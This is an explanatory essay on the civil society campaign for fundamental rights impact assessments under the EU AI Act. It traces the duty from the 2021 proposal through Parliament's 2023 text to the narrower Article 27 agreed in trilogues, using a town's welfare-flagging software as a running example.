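# Civil Society's Demand for Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments Under the EU AI Act

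## What the 2021 proposal required of organisations that use AI

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a document in which an organisation assesses, before using an AI system, how that use may affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy or protection against discrimination. Article 27 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, contains a duty to write one. The European Commission's first draft of the law, dated 21 April 2021, did not. Between 2021 and 2023, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, campaigned with Access Now and more than a hundred other organisations to add this duty. They wanted it to cover every organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, but the duty the EU adopted is narrower.

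### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first version of nearly every EU law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, must then both agree on it. Parliament's briefing on the proposal, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes the two as "on equal footing".

Parliament and the Council each work out their own version first. In Parliament, a committee drafts amendments, a member known as the rapporteur steers the file, and the full house votes. The result, "Parliament's position", is a starting point for negotiation, not law. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then settle a common text, with the Commission present, in closed meetings that officials call trilogues. The EU treaty article on lawmaking does not mention trilogues. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),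 a note on later amendments to the Act, refers to "informal contacts" between the institutions. A clause can therefore win a large majority in Parliament and still be narrowed or removed a few months later, in meetings with no public record. The whole process took a little over three years for the AI Act. EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021), a log of the file, dates the final decision to 13 June 2024.

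### Risk levels and Annex III

The proposal sorted AI systems mostly by what people use them for. The European Commission's announcement, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The memorandum that came with the legal text combines the last two. The unacceptable level was a short list of banned practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live biometric identification in public places. Most software faced no new duties, though some systems had to make clear to people that they were dealing with a machine. Most of the proposal concerned high-risk systems.

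The proposal classed an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The system could be a safety component of a product that an outside body already had to check before sale, such as certain medical devices, or its use could be listed in Annex III of the proposal. Annex III is the part that matters for impact assessments. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* described the systems listed there as "stand-alone AI systems with mainly fundamental rights implications".

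Annex III covered eight areas. Two were remote biometric identification and the safe operation of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Most of the others concerned decisions that institutions make about individuals. They included software that screens job applicants, monitors workers, marks students or decides who gets a place at a school. The list also covered systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, credit scoring (with an exception for small providers that build a system for their own use), and the dispatch of ambulances and fire engines. The last three areas included police tools for predicting reoffending or weighing evidence, systems for assessing migrants and asylum applications, and tools to assist judges. The Commission could add new uses later, but only within these eight areas.

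### Providers and deployers

Suppose a town buys software that flags welfare claims for withdrawal. The company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The town, which uses the software under its own authority, is the deployer. If the town's own staff had built it, the town would be both. The 2021 text used "user" where the final Act uses "deployer", which is misleading because "user" suggests the person affected by the software. A woman whose claim is flagged is neither provider nor deployer, and the proposal gave her almost no role.

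Nearly all the work fell to the company. It had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for the deployer, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. Before placing the system on the market, it also had to complete a conformity assessment to check that the system met those requirements. For most Annex III uses, the company did this itself, without an outside body. It verified its own quality management system, examined its own technical documentation, and confirmed that the design process matched the documentation. In the Commission's 2020 public consultation, more than half of those with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured combining self-assessment beforehand with official enforcement afterwards.

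The Commission took this arrangement from EU product safety law, which covers toys, machinery and medical devices. It makes good sense for toys because a toy that sheds small parts is dangerous in any nursery, the manufacturer knows best how it is made, and a check before sale covers every copy.

The proposal's main legal basis also favoured treating AI systems as products. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national rules so that the internal market works. Some governments were already considering national AI rules, and the European Commission feared that companies would face a different set in every country. Two of the four aims in the European Parliament's summary of the proposal concern the market: legal certainty for investment, and a single market without fragmentation. A law meant mainly to let systems circulate freely would naturally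 require one check, at the provider, and little from the thousands of organisations that use the system. The Commission also promised to stay within "the minimum necessary requirements".

This model suits rights less well than it suits small parts. Whether the town's software treats people unfairly depends partly on the code, but also on whose claims the town feeds into it, what happens after it flags a claim, and whether a clerk with enough time looks at the case before payments stop. The company can't see most of this, and that became the campaign's central criticism.

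The Commission's proposal made the provider of an AI system responsible for considering rights, not the organisation that would use the system to make decisions. In its technical documentation, the provider had to describe how the system might foreseeably endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination, given its intended purpose. That is the purpose the provider has in mind, often before it knows who its customers will be.

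### What Article 29 asked of the deployer

The deployer's duties were in Article 29 of the proposal, and there are few enough to go through.

- It had to use the system according to the provider's instructions, including the measures for human oversight that the provider had indicated. How to organise its staff for that was its own affair.
- As far as it controlled the data going in, it had to make sure that the data were relevant to the system's intended purpose.
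- It had to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it had reason to think that the system presented a risk, it had to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor. It also had to report serious incidents and malfunctions to them.
- It had to keep the logs that the system generated automatically, where it had control of them.
- Where data protection law already required it to assess the risks of processing personal data, it had to use the provider's information in doing so.

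The town could do all of this conscientiously without ever asking whether it should use software to flag claims at all, or what happens to a family that loses three months of income because its claim was wrongly flagged.

The monitoring duty comes closest to an exception, because the risks that obliged a deployer to stop using a system included risks to fundamental rights. But the town would be following the provider's instructions to look for those risks in a system already running on real claimants, and nobody had to write anything down before it started. EDRi and its partners read the article the same way in *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), which set out the campaign's alternative. They said a deployer had no obligation to analyse the effect on rights or equality, consult the groups affected, or take active steps against possible harms. They were critics of the proposal,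 but it is hard to see how a defender could read the text differently.

The Commission planned a public EU database in which providers would register stand-alone high-risk systems. The claimant could have looked up the product there, but she could not have counted on learning whether her own town had bought it, because deployers had no duty to register their use. The Commission expected the systems' transparency and traceability, together with strong controls after the fact, to provide "effective redress" for people whose rights a system infringed.

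### Which rights, and what it means to assess them

In EU law, "fundamental rights" usually means the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which the EU institutions proclaimed in 2000 and which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009. The Charter binds the EU institutions, and it binds member states, including their local authorities, when they implement EU law. Its rights mostly apply to private companies indirectly, through legislation such as data protection and equality law.

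The European Commission's list of the Charter rights at stake with AI goes well beyond private life and personal data (Articles 7 and 8). It includes human dignity, non-discrimination, equality between women and men, freedom of expression and of assembly, the right to an effective remedy and a fair trial, the presumption of innocence, the rights of children and of people with disabilities, and environmental protection. The Commission also acknowledged that its own proposal restricted the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), but argued that the restriction was proportionate.

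Most of these rights are not absolute. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a law may limit them if it leaves their essence intact and if the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. So besides noting that its software intrudes on privacy, the town has to explain what the intrusion is for, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. These are partly questions of judgement, which testing the software's accuracy can't settle.

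### Two existing models

An impact assessment is an attempt to work out the consequences of a decision before it is final. The Commission writes them for its own laws. For the AI Act, it compared several options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI systems, with particular attention to fundamental rights. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the first version a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and approved a revised version in March 2021. Not all impact assessments have a reviewer who can send them back.

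Organisations that handle personal data are familiar with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires one when a type of processing, particularly one that uses new technologies, is likely to pose a "high risk to the rights and freedoms" of individuals. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must carry out the assessment before the processing starts. In the example, the controller would be the town, not the software company.

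Article 35(7) sets the minimum content of a data protection impact assessment. The controller describes the processing and its purposes, and assesses whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to them. It also assesses the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data it processes, and sets out the measures it plans to take against those risks. If the remaining risk is high, the controller must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. It does not have to publish anything, though data protection authorities have encouraged controllers to release at least a summary. The claimant in the example has no general right under Article 35 to read what the town wrote about people like her.

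The phrase "rights and freedoms" is broad, and a thorough DPIA can go well beyond privacy. But the assessment starts from personal data, and the risks it must cover are those to the people whose data the organisation processes. The two sides have never agreed on whether a good DPIA could replace a FRIA.

The Dutch government had meanwhile developed an assessment based on fundamental rights. Its Ministry of the Interior commissioned the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA, the human rights and algorithms impact assessment) from researchers at Utrecht University. The IAMA is a long questionnaire for a project's team, including lawyers and data specialists, to discuss together. They start with why the authority wants an algorithm at all, then discuss the data and the algorithm, and then what officials will do with the output. In the last part, the team identifies which fundamental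 rights the algorithm affects and how seriously. The team then asks much the same questions as a court would: whether the algorithm serves its aim, whether a less intrusive means exists, and whether the result is proportionate.

EDRi cited the IAMA as proof that governments were willing to put duties on deployers, and wrote that it "requires public authorities to conduct impact assessments". That wording is probably too strong, because the ministry had issued the IAMA as an aid to discussion. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, called it a "tool" in a speech in Brussels in March 2022. She pointed out that the proposed AI Act required developers to assess certain risks, while privacy law required deployers to assess privacy risks, and she asked whether this was enough.

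## What the campaign asked for and how much Parliament adopted

EDRi and its allies had already spent four months pressing for a wider assessment when van Huffelen asked that question. The complaint behind their demand had appeared earlier, in August 2021, when Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) listed the "relative lack of obligations on 'users' of AI systems" among six problems with the proposal.

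### The statement of November 2021

Ten organisations wrote the joint statement of 30 November 2021. Five were digital rights groups: EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon Foundation, epicenter.works and Bits of Freedom. The others were AlgorithmWatch (which studies automated decisions), the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials (criminal justice), PICUM (the rights of undocumented migrants) and ANEC, which represents consumers when European bodies set technical standards.

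The number of signatories differs between sources because groups kept joining. Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a copy of the full statement, lists 114, and AlgorithmWatch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* lists 115. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) lists EDRi and 119 others, and by May 2022 the coalition was citing 123. The signatories included Human Rights Watch, a union of app drivers and couriers, a movement of asylum seekers in Ireland, and the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, a network of city governments whose members would have had to write some of these assessments.

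The FRIA was in the third of the statement's nine goals. Because much of the risk comes from how an organisation uses a system, the signatories wanted every deployer to carry out a FRIA before deploying any high-risk system, to check that the system complied with the Act, and to upload the information from the assessment to the EU database. For systems below the high-risk level, they asked only that the law encourage a preliminary assessment.

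The fourth goal was for deployers to register every use of a high-risk system, along with its purpose, the people it affected and the results of the assessment. This would have made the third goal useful to outsiders. The woman whose welfare claim was flagged by her town's software could then have looked up the town's use of it, not just the product.

Sarah Chander, a policy adviser at EDRi, told Computer Weekly that requiring deployers to assess AI systems before using them was among the minimum changes the Act needed. The signatories also described the statement as a baseline, because some of them wanted more.

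### From a demand to a draft article

Parliament's two lead rapporteurs published their draft report on 20 April 2022. It did not require FRIAs. Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022), the coalition's reply, credited the rapporteurs with giving deployers duties on data quality and human oversight, making public authorities register their use of high-risk systems, and requiring deployers to inform the people affected. But the groups called the missing assessment "the crucial obligation" and pointed out that members of the Dutch parliament had already backed mandatory human rights assessments for AI.

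The coalition published its amendments in May 2022. According to Access Now's timeline of the campaign, *The EU AI Act proposal*, EDRi led the drafting on impact assessments. The paper on EDRi's website only summarises the proposed articles. EDRi's longer working draft of the paper contains their wording, though several other amendments in it are still placeholders. Article 29a of the draft was a single sentence about identifying the people affected, and Article 29b set out the assessment in nine paragraphs.

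Under these articles, the town with the welfare software would first list the groups the software was likely to affect. It would describe the system's purpose and where and for how long the system would be used. Then it would verify that this use was legal under EU and national law, including fundamental rights law, accessibility law and the AI Act.

The town would then assess the likely effects on fundamental rights, including indirect effects, such as a family losing its flat after losing its benefits. It would look for specific risks to marginalised people and for any tendency to deepen existing inequalities. It would also cover effects on the environment, including energy consumption, and any other harm to the public interest. For the harms it found, it would set out what it planned to do and how well that was likely to work.

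During the assessment, the town would notify national authorities and "all relevant stakeholders", such as equality bodies, consumer agencies, data protection agencies, trade unions and employers' organisations. They would have six weeks to respond. If the town found a particular risk to one group, such as single parents, it would also have to notify organisations representing that group before switching the software on. The draft did not require the town to reply to any of these bodies.

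If the town could not identify adequate steps against the risks, "the system shall not be put into use". Without this rule the town could have recorded a serious harm and used the system anyway. But the town itself would judge whether its steps were adequate, without needing any authority's approval. In this respect the draft was weaker than the GDPR, which requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority when a high risk remains. Market surveillance authorities could take the assessment into account if they later investigated the system.

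A town that went ahead would publish the results in the EU database and repeat the assessment for "each new deployment". The draft did not define a deployment, so it is unclear whether a major software update or use in a second welfare office would have counted. A town that abandoned its plan would have had nothing to publish, although its reasons might have been the most useful information for the next town the company approached.

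The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), one of the paper's drafters, wanted more than this. In *EU AI Act must have a standardised methodology for impact assessments*, it recommended that both providers and deployers assess the impact on rights, using a detailed method that the Commission would adopt. The joint draft had neither element, so two towns with the same software could have met its terms with documents that nobody could usefully compare.

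### The case for a duty on deployers

EDRi and its partners gave three reasons for requiring fundamental rights impact assessments: harm depends on the context of use, deployers should be accountable to the people they affect, and the law should not leave rights to large technology companies.

The campaigners argued that the provider's conformity assessment may find technical faults but is "fundamentally ill-suited to identify the risks in the context of deployment". They gave the example of a facial authentication system, which may meet every technical requirement in the Act and still amount to disproportionate surveillance when installed in a particular shopping centre, where it may discourage people from exercising their rights.

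This is the campaign's best argument, and the town with its welfare software illustrates it better than the shopping centre does.

 

The shopping centre is an awkward example because the proposal would probably not have classed its facial authentication system as high-risk, in which case Article 29b would not have applied. Annex III covered remote biometric identification, which picks people out from a distance, whereas facial authentication confirms that people are who they claim to be. Legislators would first have had to accept the November statement's separate demand to add biometric verification to Annex III.

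The argument from context establishes that a check by the provider is not enough, but not whether deployers can complete the assessment. The town knows its clerks and claimants, but it may have one part-time lawyer, and weighing a limit on a Charter right takes skills that local knowledge does not provide.

On accountability, the groups argued that publication and registration together would let affected people and public interest organisations see how a deployer uses a system and, if necessary, challenge it. People can't contest a system they have never heard of, but a published assessment doesn't give them a remedy. For remedies, the coalition relied on other amendments in the EDRi draft, which would have let people complain to a national authority, receive an answer within three months and claim compensation from the deployer. Publication also doesn't guarantee candour, because a town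 that knows journalists will read its assessment has a reason to play down the risks as well as to do the work properly.

The coalition also made a more political argument about large companies. It read the proposal as assuming that providers could fix every problem with an AI system. In its view, this strengthened big technology firms and let them "entirely determine the terms of public service provision", whether or not they had the expertise or resources to protect rights, or any interest in doing so. The argument is persuasive when a public authority buys a system it barely understands and adopts the vendor's assumptions about whom to suspect. A duty to assess would at least require the authority to state its own reasons.

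Deployers also have interests that could bias an assessment. A town that buys the software to cut its welfare bill is unlikely to judge the harm to claimants neutrally. It would still depend on the company for information, and under the draft, deployers were to base their assessments on what providers supplied. The argument supports dividing responsibility between providers and deployers, which is closer to ECNL's position than to the joint draft.

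### What Parliament adopted

In April 2023, the coalition repeated its demand in an appeal, Amnesty International's *Make sure the AI act protects peoples rights* (2023). Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Amendment 413 of that position, officially published as European Parliament (2024), added a new Article 29a requiring both public and private deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

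| | Campaign's draft, 2022 | Parliament's Article 29a, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All Annex III uses | All Annex III uses except critical infrastructure |
| Timing | Before each new deployment | Before first use, and again if circumstances change |
| Legality | Fundamental rights law, other EU and national law, accessibility law and the AI Act | EU and national law on fundamental rights |
| Wider effects | Marginalised groups, inequality, environment, public interest | Marginalised and vulnerable groups, environment |
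| No way to mitigate the risks | Do not use the system | Do not use the system; inform the provider and the national authority |
| Outside bodies | Six weeks to respond | Six weeks to respond, but small and medium-sized firms need not consult |
| Publication | Results, by every deployer | Summary, by public authorities and certain large undertakings |

ECNL's *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023) called the vote "a success of civil society". For the FRIA article, the wording supports that claim. The rapporteurs' draft of April 2022 had no FRIA, and Parliament's text includes the campaign's six-week period, its list of bodies to consult and its phrase about "geographic and temporal scope". Members of Parliament or their staff evidently worked from the coalition's draft, though the wording can't show why a majority voted for the article.

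Parliament strengthened the draft in a few places. A deployer that could not plan for the risks had to tell the national authority, which then had to take the information into account in its investigations. The assessment also had to describe how the deployer would organise human oversight, complaints and redress. But where the campaign had called for "adequate steps" against the risks, Parliament called for "a detailed plan", which could still fail. Parliament also dropped the requirement to estimate how effective the measures would be.

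The change in timing is easier to defend, because a bank should not have to write the same document for every branch. But Parliament also let deployers draw, in similar cases, on assessments that providers had already carried out. That is hard to reconcile with the argument from context, because the town could reuse much of the company's own account of the software. The town would have to write a new assessment only if it considered the old one no longer suitable.

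Small and medium-sized firms still had to assess their systems, and could choose to consult outside bodies. But a small firm's software can affect many people. Under Parliament's text, a recruitment agency with forty staff could have screened thousands of applicants without notifying an equality body. The exclusion of critical infrastructure was probably a smaller loss for the campaign, since Annex III covered road traffic and utilities mainly for safety reasons.

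Parliament also allowed an exemption for public authorities in the cases covered by Article 47(1), which allowed the normal conformity assessment to be skipped for exceptional reasons such as public security. The clause is in the paragraph on consultation but refers to "this obligations", so it is unclear whether an authority could skip only the consultation or the whole impact assessment.

Parliament's text fell furthest short of the campaign's demands on publication. The woman in the town could have read a summary of the assessment because the town is a public authority, but a man rejected for a job by a private employer's software would usually have found no published summary. Other provisions required the employer to tell him that it used the system and gave him a right to an explanation. Employers also had to consult workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work. But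 outsiders could not have examined the employer's reasoning about applicants as a group, where a pattern of discrimination would show.

ECNL overstated this part of the victory when it reported that all deployers would have to register their high-risk systems in the public database. Amendment 409 limited that duty to public bodies and certain undertakings. The rules on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) were also inconsistent. Article 29a required deployers to publish the DPIA as an addendum to the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), while Article 29 required only a summary of the DPIA, and many deployers had no duty to publish the FRIA at all.

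### The appeals during the trilogues

In July 2023, a month after Parliament adopted its version and as negotiations with the Council began, the coalition published Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023), a statement with 150 numbered signatories, a few of them duplicates. The groups again asked that all public and private deployers carry out and publish a FRIA before each deployment, and involve civil society and affected people. They also wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to register its use. Their demands on publication and timing went beyond Parliament's version.

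Supporters then tried to answer objections to the duty. In an August legal opinion, *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, Lawrence-Archer (2023) concluded that FRIAs would add to the protection DPIAs provide, and that organisations could deal with the overlap by doing both together. In September the campaigning organisation Avaaz (2023) polled 800 people working in small and medium-sized firms in Spain, and 85.2% supported a legal requirement to assess effects on human rights. The poll is weak evidence about the burden on small firms because Avaaz was campaigning for the duty, only one in three respondents were using or developing AI at work, and employees who like a rule may not know what it would cost.

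Academics made their own appeal that month through the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre. Gianclaudio Malgieri, Alessandro Mantelero and Vincenzo Tiani initiated it, and it had over 100 signatories, according to the announcement reposted in Tafani's *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*. By 27 September, more than 150 professors had signed, the news agency ANSA (2023) reported. They feared that the trilogues would weaken Parliament's version, and asked the negotiators to keep and strengthen it.

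The professors set four conditions: clear parameters for assessing the impact on rights, meaningful public summaries, participation by the people affected, and a role for independent public authorities in the assessment or in auditing it. They accepted summaries, while the coalition wanted full results. But their condition on independent authorities addressed a weakness in both the coalition's draft and Parliament's article, which left the deployer to judge its own work.

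On 28 September more than 60 organisations sent legislators another open letter, this time explicitly defending Parliament's Article 29a, according to European Civic Forum's *The AI Act must protect the Rule of Law* (2023). The full letter, Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law* (2023), presented the FRIA as a safeguard on public power that should also bind police and other authorities. The signatories compared it with the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required of the largest platforms. They still wanted the findings made public, and they wanted FRIAs for all high-risk systems, although Article 29a left out critical infrastructure.

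The signatories also warned that a change to Article 6 could weaken the FRIA duty even if the wording of the duty stayed the same. Parliament and the Council had both amended the article so that a provider could decide its system was not high-risk, even if its use was listed in Annex III. The deployer's obligations would then no longer apply. If the software company decided this about its welfare product, the town would not have to write a FRIA, even if the software flagged many claimants. The signatories asked legislators to restore the Commission's original rule, under which a listed use was enough to make a system high-risk.

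## The case for a narrower duty and the text of Article 27

The open letters of September 2023 defended an article that the governments in the Council had never asked for. AlgorithmWatch's earlier *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections* had urged the Council to include the FRIA in its own text, but the Council left it out of the position it adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022.

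It did add other duties for deployers, according to the side-by-side texts in the Council of the EU's note of 24 November 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. Deployers had to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public authorities outside policing, border control and migration had to register their use of high-risk systems. The town with the welfare software would have had to register its use in the database, but not to assess beforehand how the software might affect claimants.

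### The Spanish presidency's terms

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and negotiated with Parliament on behalf of the governments. According to the digital rights organisation CDT, it began asking them on 29 June for their positions on the FRIA and other disputed points. It then set out its terms in the Council of the EU's note of 10 July 2023, an earlier paper under the same title. The note was for governments only, but the news service Agence Europe soon obtained a copy and reported the main point in *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request*.

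The presidency was willing to accept a FRIA if Parliament agreed to shrink it:

- Only deployers in the public sector would have to write one.
- They would cover only what other legal duties, such as the DPIA, left out.
- The Act already made providers responsible for risk management, data quality and information for deployers. Deployers would just verify that the provider had done this, and concentrate on "residual risks" that the provider had not mitigated.
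- The six-week consultation would become voluntary or disappear.

For the town, this would have meant going back to the DPIA it had already written, checking the company's paperwork, and adding a few pages on whatever neither covered.

The presidency's stated reason was to avoid "any overlap and additional burden", but it did not estimate the burden. It also did not argue that deployers lacked the expertise, though that would have been a fair point about towns with little legal staff. It offered the FRIA "for the sake of reaching a comprehensive compromise", as a measure that Parliament wanted and the governments could accept if it was small enough. On 14 July, the governments' ambassadors in Brussels used the note to prepare a revised negotiating mandate (Council of the EU, 2023).

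The presidency gave no reason for leaving out private companies. It could reasonably have argued that the Charter binds public authorities more directly than companies, and that a welfare claimant can't take her claim to a competing office. But the wish to avoid overlap doesn't justify the exclusion, because data protection law requires data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) from private employers as well as from towns. If duplication was the problem, the obvious remedy was to let everyone combine the DPIA with the fundamental rights impact assessment.

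### Would a FRIA have duplicated other work?

DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's trade association, put the duplication argument more bluntly. In *AI Act trilogues* (16 October 2023), it called Parliament's FRIA "well-intentioned" but "merely duplicative", and wanted the negotiators to reject it. It also thought Parliament had muddled the Act's scope by adding risks to the environment and the rule of law. That objection applied to the FRIA too, since Article 29a covered environmental harm. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* (2023) asked whether the FRIA was one of deployers' heaviest responsibilities, and noted that it came on top of other impact assessments.

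The technology companies' association CCIA Europe had argued in July that legislators should prevent duplicated requirements "at all costs". CCIA Europe's *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023) also argued that the Act's obligations should fall on whoever was best placed to identify a high-risk use and comply with the rules, "namely, the deployer". This position suited the many providers among the association's members, but it also helps the campaign, whose argument from context starts from the same premise.

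A FRIA would have overlapped with the town's DPIA, which would already cover risks to the people whose data the town used. It would mainly have added coverage of people not in the data, such as a claimant's landlord, and of rights that data protection officers seldom think about.

The FRIA overlapped much less with the provider's risk management. AWO (2023), the data rights agency behind the August legal opinion on FRIAs, agreed with the campaign that providers cannot fully assess the risks of a system in use, and added that the Act's reporting and surveillance rules apply only after a risk has appeared. The Council's drafting supports AWO. Its 2022 position limited the provider's risk management to risks that the provider could reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, and the Council of the EU's note of 25 September 2023 shows that the negotiators had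 provisionally kept this limit. The company can't redesign the town's welfare office, so if the danger is that hurried clerks will approve whatever the software flags, the company may have no duty to deal with it. Without a FRIA, the Act would not have required the town to assess that danger in advance either.

In the same September note, the presidency also proposed removing exemptions for micro and small firms from two high-risk categories, credit scoring and life and health insurance, because the impact on rights "would not depend on the size of the company". The proposal concerned the list in Annex III, not the FRIA, but these are the two uses that later brought ordinary private companies under Article 27, which has no exemption for small firms.

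### How the negotiators reached a deal

The FRIA was on the agenda for the 18 July trilogue, but the negotiators made most of their progress on measures to support innovation. On 13 October, the presidency circulated discussion papers on fundamental rights, sustainability and workplace decisions to seek governments' views, according to a press report reposted in apDC's *AI Act* (2023). The October trilogues did not settle the FRIA either. In November, Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, asked the negotiators to keep the private sector in scope and give deployers "prescriptive guidance" on what information to collect.

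By 24 November, the presidency was telling the governments that "some form" of FRIA was "absolutely necessary" for an overall agreement with Parliament. It added that the FRIA was closely linked to which AI practices to ban and which exceptions to allow the police. Governments cared a great deal about both. The presidency was evidently treating the FRIA as something to trade, which may explain why it argued so little about the duty's merits.

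In the Council of the EU's November note, the presidency asked the governments to accept a "light version". The draft was slightly wider than the presidency's July terms because it included private companies providing "services of general interest", defined as services that national authorities classify as such and that therefore carry public service obligations. Deployers would notify the market surveillance authority of their results on a standard form instead of holding a six-week consultation. The presidency's version also left out Parliament's check that the use was lawful, which an earlier joint draft had kept in square brackets to mark it as unsettled.

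The last trilogue, from 6 to 8 December, ended in a deal. The article the EU adopted is somewhat stronger than the presidency's November draft. It covers credit scoring and life and health insurance, and it restores the provisions on internal governance and complaint mechanisms. Deployers must consider specific risks to all the groups they are likely to affect, whereas the draft mentioned only vulnerable people. In exceptional cases, such as public security, deployers are exempt only from the notification, which resolves the ambiguity in Parliament's text. Parliament had wanted more in each of these areas, so it probably won the changes, but there is no public record of who proposed what in the meetings.

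The Council described the result differently to different audiences. Its press release on the deal, *Artificial intelligence act*, presented the FRIA as "better protection of rights". The presidency assured the governments in a Council note of 26 January 2024 that the obligation was "relatively easy to comply with". Both descriptions can be true, since the Commission had proposed no FRIA and Parliament had proposed a much heavier one.

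### What Article 27 requires

The 2024 wording, which the European Commission reproduces in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, requires public bodies and private entities that provide public services to write a FRIA for every Annex III system they use, except those for critical infrastructure. Other deployers must write one only if they use AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

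The assessment has six parts:

1. the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
2. the period of use and how often the deployer will use the system;
3. the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information;
5. how the deployer will carry out human oversight, according to the provider's instructions;
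6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

The town could write most of this from its own files. It would explain that the software scores each claim on arrival, that a clerk then reviews the highest-scoring claims, and that the process will run daily for three years. The risks of harm are more difficult to describe, since the town would have to consider, for instance, whether the software flags single parents more often because their incomes change from month to month.

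Once the town has found such a risk, it doesn't have to plan how to prevent it. The sixth part concerns measures for when a risk has materialised, so a procedure for handling complaints from families whose payments have stopped may be enough. Article 27 doesn't require the town to verify that its use of the system is lawful, or to ask whether a less intrusive method would work. Lawyers may well advise clients to do more. The law firm guide *EU AI Act unpacked #6* (Freshfields, 2024) suggests that organisations assess and quantify the impact on rights, and take measures to minimise it. This is sensible but goes beyond the six parts.

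Article 27 also does not forbid deployers to use a system that they expect to cause harm. The town could write that the software will probably cut off some families by mistake, describe its complaints procedure, and switch the software on. Other rules might still prevent this. Discrimination law applies regardless of what the town writes in the FRIA, data protection law may require the town to consult the data protection authority first, and Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think that it presents a risk. But Article 27 does not include the campaign's explicit rule against use, which Parliament had kept in a modified form.

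The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, as Parliament had already allowed. If the town later considers one of the six parts out of date, it must update the information, whereas Parliament would have required a new assessment.

After finishing the FRIA, the town notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits a completed questionnaire, based on a template the AI Office must develop. The town doesn't need the authority's approval or have to wait for a reply.

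On overlap with data protection law, the presidency told the governments in January 2024 that deployers would need a FRIA only for aspects that other obligations did not cover. The adopted wording is less definite. Where a DPIA already meets one of the obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" that DPIA. The July 2026 amendments, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, also allow deployers to refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA.

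Consultation has moved to Recital 96, in the Act's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. Under Recital 96, deployers, particularly in the public sector, "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The town may invite a single parents' association to comment, but it could have done so without the Act.

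| | Campaign's draft, 2022 | Parliament's text, 2023 | The Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Every deployer of an Annex III system | Every deployer, except for critical infrastructure | Public bodies and private providers of public services, except for critical infrastructure; any deployer for credit scoring and for life and health insurance |
| Contents | Purpose, scope, affected groups, legality, effects on rights, inequality, environment and public interest, steps against harm and their likely effectiveness | Purpose, scope, affected groups, legality, effects on rights, vulnerable groups and environment, mitigation plan, oversight and redress | Process, period and frequency, affected groups, specific risks of harm, oversight, measures if risks materialise |
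| Duty to stop | Yes, without adequate steps against the risks | Yes, without a detailed mitigation plan | None in Article 27 |
| Consultation | Six weeks for authorities and stakeholders to respond | Six weeks, but voluntary for small and medium-sized firms | None required; Recital 96 says "could" |
| Publication | Results, by every deployer | Summary, by public authorities and certain large undertakings | Summary, by public authorities, except in policing and migration |
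| Repetition | Each new deployment | New assessment if circumstances change | Update if information is out of date |

### Four deployers under the scope rule

Whether an organisation must write a FRIA depends on what it uses the system for. Except for credit and insurance uses, it also depends on what kind of organisation it is.

The first example is a city that ranks benefit claims to decide which ones to investigate. It must write a FRIA because it is a public body and Annex III covers this use. Its supplier might want to declare the software not high-risk, since the final Act kept a version of the opt-out that the September letter had warned about. But the opt-out excludes systems that profile people, and software that ranks claimants by their personal circumstances almost certainly profiles them.

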